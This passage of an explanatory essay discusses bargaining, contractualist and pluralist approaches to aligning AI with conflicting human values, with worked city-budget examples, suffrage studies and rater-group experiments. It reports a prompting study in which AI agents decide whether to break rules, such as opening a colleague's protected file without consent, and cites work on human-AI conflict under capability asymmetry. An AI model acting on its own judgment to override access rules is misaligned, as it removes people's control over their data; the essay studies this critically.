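A defender can reply that people often honour bets they have lost. A homeowner whose house doesn't burn down still pays for last year's insurance. But a court can enforce an insurance contract, whereas two countries that share a powerful AI system may have nobody to enforce theirs. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their contracts depend on principals staying willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, and they leave the case of principals who keep some control over the system to future work.

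### Should a bargain reflect actual power?

The most serious objection to the bargaining view is that it rewards power. In the city, each unit added to the established residents' fallback raises the road budget by half a unit, and so does each unit taken from the newer residents' fallback. This gives residents a reason to make threats. Suppose the established residents could sabotage the stopgap budget so that clinics got nothing, but doing so would lower their own fallback by 10. Threatening this would move the disagreement point from (50, 20) to (40, 0) and raise the road budget from 65 to 70, without their having to carry out the threat.

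Nash avoided this problem in his 1950 paper by considering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, a condition rarely met in politics.

Power can also affect the outcome through bargaining skill. In the asymmetric version of Nash's rule, a party with bargaining power p gets that share of the gains from agreement. Starting from (50, 20), established residents with p = 0.9 would take 27 of the 30 units at stake, leaving clinics with 23 in total. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this version to bargaining between humanity and the population of AI systems. Its model includes the fraction of their earlier payoff that people would lose in a conflict, and its thesis is that mutually beneficial exchange is unstable when one side is much more capable. If that is right, people should not rely on bargaining to protect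 them from more capable systems.

Defenders can answer that describing power is different from approving of it. A learner that treats the 90/10 budget as the city's values has already endorsed the power behind it without noticing. The bargaining model separates what people want from what they can force others to accept, which makes it possible to keep the first and replace the second. A designer could set the disagreement point by rights instead:

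| Basis for the disagreement point | Fallbacks (roads, clinics) | Roads | Clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual power before the vote | 80, 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Actual power after the vote | 50, 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Equal fallback for each group | 20, 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal fallback for each resident | 42, 18 | 62 | 38 |

The last row assumes that the city has 70 established residents and 30 newer ones, and that a guaranteed budget of 60 units is divided equally among them.

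The last two rows show that "equal rights" does not specify a single settlement. Treating groups equally also makes the result depend on how people are grouped. If the newer residents split into two parties with the same interests and a fallback of 20 each, Nash's rule extended to three parties maximises (x − 20)(80 − x)². Roads then fall from 50 to 40, even though nobody's interests have changed.

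A settlement based on rights may also fail to hold. Before the vote, the established residents can get 80 on their own, so they would reject both 50 and 62. After the vote, they can get only 50 on their own, so an even split gives them no reason to cooperate, but a 62/38 split leaves both groups better off than no deal. A system meant to keep the peace therefore has to account for each group's actual power, though simply deferring to that power would not be fair.

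### People who cannot threaten anyone

Children and future people have no fallback they could improve and no cooperation they can withhold, so in a bargain based on actual power they get only what the other parties choose to give them.

One reply is to appoint a trustee for future residents. Suppose the city could also put money into a reserve for them, with a utility equal to its size. If only the two present groups bargain from (50, 20), the reserve gets nothing. If a trustee joins with a fallback of zero, the three parties divide the 30 units at stake equally, giving 60 for roads, 30 for clinics and 10 for the reserve. If the law also guarantees the reserve 15 units, only 15 remain at stake, and the result is 55, 25 and 20.

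The trustee's share therefore depends on a decision to include future people and on the fallback that others grant them. The trustee also has to guess what future people will want, which raises the difficulties of extrapolation again.

Another reply is to simulate the negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, look for solutions that could benefit them all, and work out what each person would consent to. The list includes people who have no means of threatening the others. But an agreement simulated under idealised conditions binds nobody, and its appeal comes from the fairness of those conditions, so it gives alignment a different basis from an actual bargain.

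### Comparing and measuring utilities

Critics of adding up utilities often object that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This objection applies more to Harsanyi's sum than to Nash's product. Suppose we multiply all of the first cake owner's utilities by ten. With equal weights, the sum is now higher if she gets the whole cake (300) than if the cake is split evenly (200 + 20). With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is still higher if the cake is split evenly (200 × 20) than if she gets all of it (300 × 0).

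Nash's rule still requires a measure of how strongly each party prefers some outcomes to others on that party's own scale, which people often can't provide. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) considers a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. It proves that no algorithm with this information alone can find Nash's solution in every standard bargaining game. It proposes a different solution that also takes into account how far each party is from its preferred outcome.

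The rule can also penalise need, and better measurement would not fix this. Suppose the newer residents have no clinic at all, so the first few units matter most to them and their utility is √(100 − x). From the disagreement point (80, 0), Nash's rule now gives roads 93.3 and clinics 6.7, instead of 90 and 10. The newer residents get less because they are more anxious to secure a small gain than to hold out for a larger one. That is a poor reason to give them a smaller clinic, even if it may realistically predict how they would fare in negotiations.

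### Incentives to exaggerate

A party that knows how the system works may misreport its position. If the newer residents claim their fallback is 30 instead of 20, the road budget falls from 65 to 60. The established residents have the same incentive. If both groups add 20 to their true fallbacks, they report (70, 40), which adds up to more than 100. No deal then appears possible, and the city ends up with the stopgap budget both groups wanted to avoid.

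People may report their preferences strategically to influence the final model, so developers have to design the reporting procedure as well as the objective. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey that includes a method called Pessimistic Nash Bargaining, makes this point about training models on feedback from conflicting groups. Critch lists the same problem among those that negotiable reinforcement learning has not solved.

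Beliefs may be easier to elicit honestly than fallbacks. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* thought the method removed the problem of cheating, because a principal who reports inaccurate beliefs loses weight. This is nearly right in the rain example. Suppose one principal believes that the probability of rain is 0.8, and the other reports 0.5. If they start with equal weights, the first principal maximises her expected weight by reporting 0.83 instead of 0.8, but this raises her expected weight only from 0.5495 to 0.55.

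The simplest remedy for exaggerated fallbacks is to make the fallbacks public. If the law states exactly what each service gets when budget talks fail, neither group can gain by exaggerating its fallback. The groups would then compete over the law itself, and the threats and unequal power that shaped the old budget may also influence it.

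## The case for standards that affected people could accept

If the city's two groups are going to compete over the law that sets their fallbacks, they need a way to tell whether it is fair. On the fifth view, a law is fair if everyone it affects could accept it on fair terms. The same test applies to AI systems. Each should follow standards suited to its role, such as drafting a budget or assisting one person, and the people it affects should be able to revise those standards.

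A system that drafts the city's budget would then have to learn standards that the people affected could accept. These might require it to explain every large cut and to count a resident's need for a clinic whether or not she can vote. The budget could change every year under the same standards. If the system had to justify the budget to everyone it affected, it would also have needed to consider the newer residents' objections before they could vote, even though the spending record showed no sign of them.

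### From preferences to standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target, whether a system serves one person or many. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. People construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference is therefore evidence of what matters to someone, not the most basic fact about it.
2. People can't always weigh their values on one scale, so they sometimes have no complete ranking for a system to learn.
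3. Preferences depend on the context, on when we ask, and on other people. A reward model fitted in one setting may fail in another.
4. When someone's preferences conflict, they don't determine which of them a system should follow. That takes a standard for what counts as helping her.
5. Developers already use such standards. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves.
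6. Adding up many people's preferences requires a scale for comparing them, and any such scale needs a justification that the preferences don't supply. The people affected should agree on standards instead.

Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. An extra £100 a year for doctors probably wouldn't settle the matter, though it would if she were indifferent. A reward function can't represent her position, because it must give one career a higher number or give both the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions work well enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality.

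Someone who wants to keep preferences as the target could object to the fourth step by appealing to what people would prefer with full information and no addictions. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* that somebody must still decide what counts as full information and which choices to discount, and that preferences alone can't settle this. The fifth step is persuasive too, since a rater may see that one answer is more truthful and still enjoy the flattering one more. But raters can disagree about what "helpful" means, so moving from preferences to standards doesn't remove the disagreement.

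### When a person's values change

An AI can serve the man who stopped taking his medicine by aiming at what he would want if he knew more. This approach doesn't work for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, in which someone comes to care about different things without becoming better informed or more rational. She may drift into new concerns, deliberately take up a new way of life, or have an experience, such as raising a child, that changes what matters to her.

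If the system follows a person's current preferences, it may shift or manipulate them in the process. If it averages over her past, present and future selves, someone has to choose the weights, and averaging treats her as though she were several people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that would stay uncertain about what its user wants and wouldn't assume that her preferences at work also apply at home. When she has to choose between options that are hard to compare, it would help her understand them and leave the decision to her. It would give weight to her values as well as her latest request, let those values change without manipulating her, and refuse to help her harm other people.

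These ideals don't settle what to do about Alice, who asked for healthy meals in January and fast food in June. Respect for her autonomy favours ordering the fast food, while respect for her underlying values may favour refusing. People who disagree about which request the assistant should follow might still accept a rule that takes no position on which preference is wiser. For example, an assistant could let users restrict their own later choices, and lift the restriction one day after they ask it to. Alice would get no fast food tonight, but she could change her diet permanently from tomorrow. She would have known this when she made her request in January.

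### Fair agreement and unequal bargaining

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed in 2020 that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this proposal too abstract to put into practice. They suggest that the people affected negotiate narrower standards for each role.

A negotiated standard isn't automatically fair. Before the vote, the established residents could have told the newer ones to accept 10 units for clinics because the alternative was nothing. That would have given the newer residents a reason to give in, but it wouldn't have justified the budget. "The bridge will collapse without repairs" could justify the budget, because the newer residents can recognise this as a good reason even if they would rather have a clinic.

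There are at least two ways to make this more precise. An agreement might count as fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting position, or it might have to rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second, which also covers cases where someone has to lose, such as an agreement to compensate a person for harm.

Their copyright example shows how far this approach can depart from counting preferences. Suppose a language model can write stories that copy published work. To use invented numbers, ninety readers would each gain 1 and ten writers would each lose 5. The readers would win a vote 90 to 10, and the total gain would be 90 − 50 = 40. But each writer would have a much stronger complaint against allowing the copying than any reader would have against forbidding it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might therefore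 have a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest that developers might ask the people most at risk, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

This seems to bring back the comparisons between people questioned in the sixth step. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject all such comparisons, only the assumption that one scale can settle every case. If wearing a mask is inconvenient for one person but will keep another from falling seriously ill, most of us can tell whose claim is stronger, but harder cases remain open.

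They argue that agreed standards are more realistic than asking a company to build a machine that benefits everyone impartially, because even self-interested parties gain from cooperating. But as the city's budget showed, self-interest doesn't lead a group to offer fair terms while it can do better alone. When it can, fair standards need other support, such as courts, public pressure or a sense of justice.

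### When to simulate an agreement

People can't hold a meeting every time a system has to decide something. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that a system should approximate the agreement they would reach, and put more effort into this when a mistake would be costly. It can save effort by simulating the negotiation or reusing an earlier result, and by settling many cases at once:

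| What needs settling | People negotiate | The system simulates | The system reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly debates a proposal | Work out what the people affected would agree to | Follow the closest precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health body sets priorities for scarce resources | Infer how much weight a decision seems to give each person | Apply weights from an earlier agreement |
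| A rule for many cases | A legislature passes a law | Ask what would happen if everyone followed the rule | Apply the rule |

Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m. On most nights the system should apply the ban. But if every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing it protects nobody. A system that understands why the town made the rule could recognise this exception.

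The paper suggests choosing the method with the highest expected value of Nash's product of gains, minus the value of the resources the method uses. Suppose that following a rule gives two neighbours a gain of 3 each, for a product of 9, and uses resources worth 0.5. Simulating a negotiation uses resources worth 4. With probability p, the simulation finds an arrangement with gains of 5 and 4, for a product of 20. Otherwise, the neighbours follow the rule's arrangement. The rule is worth 8.5 and the simulation is worth 9 + 11p − 4, so simulating is better when p is above about 32%.

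This formula has a flaw that Nash's own rule avoids. If we measure one neighbour's gains in units half as large, both products double but the costs stay the same, and the threshold falls to about 16%. The system would then simulate negotiations more often even though nothing about the neighbours has changed. The paper presents the formula as only one way to make the idea precise, and its experiment used simpler advice that doesn't depend on the formula: to simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule.

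### What the prompting experiment found

The researchers tested the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The main test had 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when it could not contact him. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, it would do more harm and bring a smaller benefit to only one person.

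Each model answered under four prompts: give only a yes or no, apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between the last two methods. All the prompts worked well on the easy cases. On the hard ones, applying rules often gave the wrong answer, while simulating a negotiation was almost always right but used the most text. Letting the model choose gave high accuracy with less text than simulating every time, and helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

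These results show that models can follow the procedure, but provide little evidence that real people would accept the outcome. The researchers chose the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. The negotiation prompt told models to seek mutual benefit and ignore assumptions about rights, so it largely described how to reach the answers scored as correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped write the stories on which it was later tested.

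A harder test would include people who turn out not to consent. Suppose an agent that opens protected files is right about the owner's consent 95% of the time. Each correct guess produces 10 units of benefit, but each mistake does 300 units of harm because the file holds medical records. The agent then does harm on average, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5. People who know that simulations can fail might reasonably prefer a strict rule that an agent must ask first. They may also care about being asked even when the agent would have guessed correctly.

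The approach has an advantage when circumstances or values change. A system that represents the reasons for a rule can detect when those reasons no longer apply, then simulate a new negotiation or consult people again. Having the system propose a new rule would be safer than letting it adopt one on its own.

### Living with lasting disagreement

Simulating an agreement assumes that one exists. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues prefer to assume that deep disagreements will last. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree. Yudkowsky's proposal fits this idea, since he hopes that many conflicts will disappear once people know more.

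Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the laws, customs and institutions that let them live together. People disagree, for example, about whether fair shares are equal or should depend on need, effort or rank. On this account, societies make progress when they find better ways to manage such conflicts, even if nobody changes their mind.

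For AI, this means many specialised systems instead of one meant to suit everyone. A joke that works in a comedy writer's assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support bot, even if both use the same model. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets. The systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would each control some decisions. Spreading power in this way also addresses what they see as the main danger, that one group or system gains enough power to dominate the rest.

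Leibo and colleagues are right that cooperation doesn't have to wait for agreement. But the centuries of dispute between Christians and Buddhists over whether people have souls show that the question is hard to settle, and enough reflection might still settle it. Leibo and colleagues assume it wouldn't, but they treat this assumption as a choice of starting point, and they think it is the more practical choice.

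Leibo and colleagues' account also differs from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' in how it explains why arrangements last. People may obey a rule because they think the process behind it was legitimate, but also because they fear punishment, benefit from the rule or are used to it. One of Leibo and colleagues' examples is the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States, which many white Southerners never accepted. Yet coercion had also kept segregation in place for decades. We can't judge which arrangement was better by stability alone, so the patchwork account also needs some test of fairness. That test is needed within each community too, because the people who customise a system may not speak for those they govern.

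### Why written standards need interpretation

Even people who agree on a standard can't write down everything it requires. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares training a language model to writing a contract. The developer or user is the principal, the model is the agent, and the contract pairs an action with a reward. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every possible request and answer. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation or verify every relevant fact, and drafting a clause for each possibility would be impractical.

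Human contracts have the same gaps, and people rely on law and shared customs to fill them. A caterer who has promised lunch at noon knows not to serve it during a fire alarm, although the contract doesn't mention one. Stańczak and colleagues want models to learn more of these background norms. They add that the norms change. A model trained mostly on text from before the Covid pandemic might still treat working from home as unprofessional.

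Some gaps need only interpretation, but others need a new agreement. Suppose the city promised never to cut emergency care and now proposes to replace half its ambulances with a telephone advice line. If everyone agrees the promise was meant to get injured people treated quickly, the city can check whether the advice line does that. But if the promise came from a strike settlement, the nurses may say it was meant to protect their jobs. Reading the text more carefully won't settle this disagreement, so the city has to negotiate again. Extending the vote to newer residents creates a similar need for negotiation, because they had no part in the original promise.

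Stańczak and colleagues also present the criticism that the contract comparison makes the gaps look like a technical problem for developers, when the real issue is the political question of who gets to decide what the model should do. On this view, the gaps are an opportunity for teachers, doctors and other users, who could work out over time what they want from the systems in their own fields if developers gave them practical ways to shape those systems.

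### Company constitutions and public input

The closest things to written standards in commercial AI are documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic published a constitution in 2023, and *Resource Rational Contractualism* cites a newer one from 2026. Anthropic also introduced a training method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the constitution's principles. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, then use further judgements based on the same principles to build a reward model.

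These documents state standards for a role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but they don't come from a negotiation among everyone affected. Stańczak and colleagues report that, as of 2025, developers mostly wrote their rules after consulting legal and other experts. Developers also adapted texts such as the UN's declaration of human rights, asked for public input, or in some cases followed their designers' instincts. Consultation can improve a document, but it isn't agreement if the company decides whom to ask and which answers to use. Consultation also gives people little control over later changes unless they can reopen the question themselves.

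Public input can be hard to use, too. Edelman and colleagues point out that one public constitution-writing exercise produced the principle "The AI should be fun", which is difficult to apply consistently. People may also offer political slogans that hide what they care about. Even a sensible principle leaves many choices open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model that has to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

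Edelman and colleagues therefore want standards that record what each value means, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. The moral graph is one of their examples. They admit that most of this work is still theoretical. It might be easier to borrow from law, which also relies on text but adds procedures for interpreting it and a record of past decisions. For instance, a company could publish its rulings on difficult cases and let outsiders appeal them.

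### Institutions that respond too slowly

If standards need frequent revision, existing institutions may be too slow to revise them. Suppose a public body reviews a system's standards every four years. On average, two years will pass between a change in people's values and the next review, and a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will make 7.3 million in that time. Edelman and colleagues say that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

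Their answer is to redesign institutions along with AI systems. A system that does exactly what a company wants can still harm people if the company's goals are bad. A social media user may want meaningful connection, for example, but the platform measures daily active users and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues make three proposals that involve negotiation:

- **Between AI systems:** systems that negotiate for people or states would commit themselves to stated values, so that others could predict how they would behave in unforeseen situations. They would also check whether they could justify a deal to everyone involved.
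- **In markets:** an AI intermediary would bargain for thousands of customers at once, and pay suppliers according to how much their customers benefit instead of how long they stay subscribed.
- **In government:** AI representatives with a detailed model of what citizens value would respond to fast-moving decisions, and explain their positions in a form that people could check.

The third proposal addresses speed most directly. Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI system gets permits for a construction project before the many people it will displace have had time to respond. An AI representative could object within minutes, but it would be acting on a prediction of what those people would say, and they might never have agreed to that. Edelman and colleagues list democratic legitimacy at this speed as an open problem.

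It would help to let such representatives delay the permits but not approve them, so that a wrong prediction would delay the company without causing anyone to lose their home. Developers can also avoid some negotiations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when a system barely affects outsiders, its users can choose their own standards, which leaves slow public procedures for the cases that need them.

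### People who reasonably refuse

Some people will still reject a standard after a fair hearing, and they may have good reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies. A system can follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to, which avoids constant negotiation. Groups that disagree can each run their own system where it does little harm to others. If a system could do serious harm, people still have a strong interest in agreeing on minimal safety standards. People should also find it easier to agree on a few principles than on a single ranking of every possible outcome.

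The last two replies are plausible, but they cover only part of the problem. People can agree that a hospital should treat patients fairly and still disagree about whether the youngest or the sickest should go first. They can't each have their own system either, because the hospital has one queue. Hypothetical agreement doesn't help much with someone who has heard the arguments and still says no. Claiming that she would accept the standard if she were reasonable requires an account of what is reasonable, and she may dispute that too.

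She might still accept a decision she thinks is wrong if the procedure was fair. As Leibo and colleagues note, people often obey a judge who rules against them because they regard the court as legitimate. But this depends on having access to the court. A resident without a vote has much less reason to respect the council's decision than one who voted and lost.

Agreement also can't determine whose agreement matters. If the city pollutes a river in the next valley, its residents may disagree about whether it owes the people there a justification. A vote among residents would already exclude those people. Someone has to draw the first boundary without everyone's consent. The best available safeguard may be to let people outside the boundary challenge it before a body that the city doesn't control.

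## Does the record show what excluded groups want?

When the city extended the vote to newer residents, spending on clinics rose from 10 units to 35, although no resident had changed her mind. Someone who wants a system to serve one stable objective would say that the newer residents' needs always counted and that the old budgets recorded them poorly. Someone who treats social goals as a bargain could accept the same facts but conclude that the city had no goal that included those needs until the newer residents could vote.

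### The case that the target stayed the same

An impartial objective covers everyone a decision affects, whether or not they can vote. Suppose the city spends x of its 100 budget units on roads and the rest on clinics. Each of the 70 established residents gets a utility of ln(x), and each of the 30 newer ones gets ln(100 − x). Total utility is 70 ln(x) + 30 ln(100 − x), which is highest with 70 units for roads and 30 for clinics. This optimum is the same before and after the vote because the formula doesn't depend on who can vote. The 90/10 budgets were biased evidence about it, much as a telephone poll is biased evidence about public opinion if some people have no telephone. Reaching those people changes the poll's estimate without changing public opinion.

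This view easily explains what was wrong with the old budget, because if the newer residents' needs counted all along, the city was already treating them badly. Their complaint is harder to explain if a society's goals are whatever the people with a say agree on. A system with an impartial objective also wouldn't have to wait for a political change that might never come. It could use surveys or clinic waiting lists to estimate the needs of people without a vote, and recommend 70/30 in the first year.

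### The case that the target moved

Defenders of the bargain reply that the formula hides several decisions: to add up utilities instead of multiplying gains, to give every resident the same weight, and to leave out people who live outside the city. Data about what individuals want can't settle these decisions. In practice the people with a say make them, so changing who has a say can change the target.

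A vote also makes people less dependent on others' goodwill and lets them raise new questions, which being counted in someone else's calculation doesn't. Before the newer residents could vote, they relied on the established ones to count them fairly and to keep doing so, which is the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson described. Once they can vote, they might ask why the city builds no housing, a question that an objective with terms only for roads and clinics can't express.

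On the complaint about the old budget, defenders can argue that exclusion is wrong because it denies people a say, even if someone else gets the amount right.

People have needs before anyone counts them, but ranking budgets for the whole city requires a rule for combining those needs. Evidence can help with the narrower question of whether excluded people already wanted what they later voted for, and whether a learner could have found this out from the existing record.

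### Wanting what one can get

The newer residents are missing from the city's voting record. Data about their behaviour could also mislead a learner, because choices depend on what is available. A woman who never visits a clinic may live two hours from the nearest one. A learner can allow for the journey if its data include it, but otherwise it will infer that she places little value on health care.

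People may also adapt their wishes to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox believes this, so even an honest answer to a survey would hide his loss. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, partly by asking whether a preference reverses when the options do. For example, a man who moves from the countryside to a city may come to prefer the city. If he learned what cities offer, he will still prefer the city after he has to move back, but if he only adapted, he will go back to preferring the countryside.

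The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, and there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who has written about poor women in India, argues that policy should therefore secure certain abilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health, instead of relying on how satisfied people say they are.

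Adaptive preferences are a problem for both an impartial sum and a bargain. An impartial sum that included the widows' answers would still give them little health care, and a bargain would do no better if they asked for little. A defender of the impartial objective could measure illness directly, but the target would then be people's health rather than what they say they want. The concept of adaptive preferences is also easy to abuse, because an outsider can call any answer they dislike an adaptation.

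### Women's suffrage and child deaths

Political history offers some tests, because governments extended the vote on known dates. American women gained the vote in different states at different times between 1869 and 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) looked for sudden breaks in the trends of legislators' votes, public spending and child deaths when each state's law took effect. A nationwide change, such as a new medical discovery, can't easily explain breaks that follow each state's date.

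Legislators immediately changed how they voted, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. In a summary of this and earlier work, Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) put the increase at 36% for health spending and 24% for social spending.

The causes of death support the explanation. Much of the new money paid for door-to-door campaigns about household hygiene, and deaths fell only from infectious diseases that good hygiene helps prevent. If the states that extended the vote had simply been getting richer, deaths from other causes would probably have fallen too. The main weakness is that states chose when to pass their laws, and a state where reformers were gaining strength might have expanded public health anyway. Miller compared the suffrage dates with those of other reforms, such as mothers' pensions and limits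 on women's working hours, but such comparisons can't rule out every other cause.

*Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo et al., 2020) reports a similar pattern in 3,167 Brazilian municipalities between 2000 and 2015. Electing a female mayor was associated with lower mortality among children under five, as was a rise in women's share of state or federal legislators to at least 20%. Brazilian women had been voting for decades by then, so these results concern who holds office rather than who can vote.

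### The end of literacy tests

*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which abolished the literacy tests that seven southern US states used to keep Black residents from registering. The tests had little to do with literacy. Registrars told Black applicants with law degrees that they had misinterpreted legal terms. Black registration in the seven states rose from 33.8% to 56.5% between 1964 and 1968.

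The study measures changes in state payments to counties, and combines three comparisons:

1. payments before the Act with payments after it;
2. counties with a larger Black share of the population with counties with a smaller one;
3. the seven states with four other southern states that had no literacy tests.

Suppose that in the seven states, payments grew by 30 percentage points more in heavily Black counties than in other counties, and that in the other four states the difference was 20 points. The 20 points might reflect civil rights activism across the whole South, so the estimated effect of removing the tests is the remaining 10.

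Counties received roughly 5% more in state payments per resident over the next decade and a half for each additional 10 percentage points of Black population. For the average county in the seven states, the increase was 12.4%. Nearly three quarters of state payments to local governments went to education. School enrolment also rose among Black teenagers there, which suggests that the money reached Black families as well as the counties where they lived.

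The comparison is imperfect because the seven states had higher child poverty than the other four, and their counties had about twice the Black population share on average. Turnout figures don't give voters' race, so some of the new voters may have been white. But payments had followed similar trends in both sets of states before the Act, and the result held when Cascio and Washington gave more weight to the counties that were most alike. They weighted counties by population. When they counted every county equally, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

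### Old wishes or new ones

Some records suggest that many people already wanted what they got after gaining the vote, although neither study includes a survey of what they wanted beforehand. American women had promoted household hygiene through charities before governments took over much of the work. Cascio and Washington quote Martin Luther King, who wrote a few months before the Act that Black voters could remove officials who blocked "decent housing, public safety, jobs and decent integrated education." After the Act, more state money went to the places where those voters lived.

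The change in policy didn't require new politicians either. The South had no Black governors during the period, and very few Black state legislators. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, promised segregation forever in 1963, but said in 1971 that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. The simpler explanation for this shift is that he needed Black votes, but a learner that studied only his decisions might conclude that his values had changed.

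Most of these wishes seem to be old ones that governments had not previously taken into account. Defenders of the impartial objective can argue that the needs existed before the vote and that a fair observer could have found evidence of them outside the budget, while defenders of the bargain can point out that governments acted on those needs only when the people concerned could vote. Some wishes may also have been new. The discovery that bacteria cause disease gave parents new reasons to care about hygiene, and campaigning for the vote may have changed what people thought they could reasonably demand.

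### Training models on one group's ratings

AI developers also decide who has a say, because they choose the raters. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot responses to questions about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness.

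People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They also varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, which the researchers averaged over seven base models:

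| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |
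| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | Toxicity | 0.139 lower |

The developer's choice of whose ratings to use made a consistent difference, but how it handled disagreement and which training method it used made larger differences. A group's ratings can therefore be included in the data and still have little influence on the model.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The first claim has better support than the second. Like majority voting, averaging each response's ratings hides who disagreed, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating did (0.242). The useful information may be how strongly people objected overall, rather than which of them objected. Using only responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, but this rule discards most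 of the data.

The scores also reflect the standards of a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but we can't tell from this whether Black users would find the model trained on Black participants' ratings less emotionally aware. They might prefer it. Researchers could find out by asking members of each group to rate the finished models. Even then, a group's average would hide a lot of variation, because people within each group often disagreed about toxicity too.

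### How pooled comparisons pick a winner

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often an option wins, on average, against the alternatives.

When the model fits as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each option against the alternatives equals the actual average. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so it must also have a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

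Suppose a chatbot can give answer a, b or c, and people rank them as follows:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 original raters | a | b | c |
| 40 original raters | b | c | a |
| 30 newcomers | c | a | b |

A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1. With only the original raters, a gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, b gets 60 + 40 × 2 = 140, and c gets 40. The system learns to prefer b, although 60 of the 100 raters put a first.

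When the newcomers join, they add 30 points to a and 60 to c, so the totals are 150 for a, 140 for b and 100 for c. The system now ranks a first, although none of the original raters changed their minds and the newcomers prefer c to a and a to b. Anyone who saw only the system's answers might wrongly conclude that the newcomers wanted a most.

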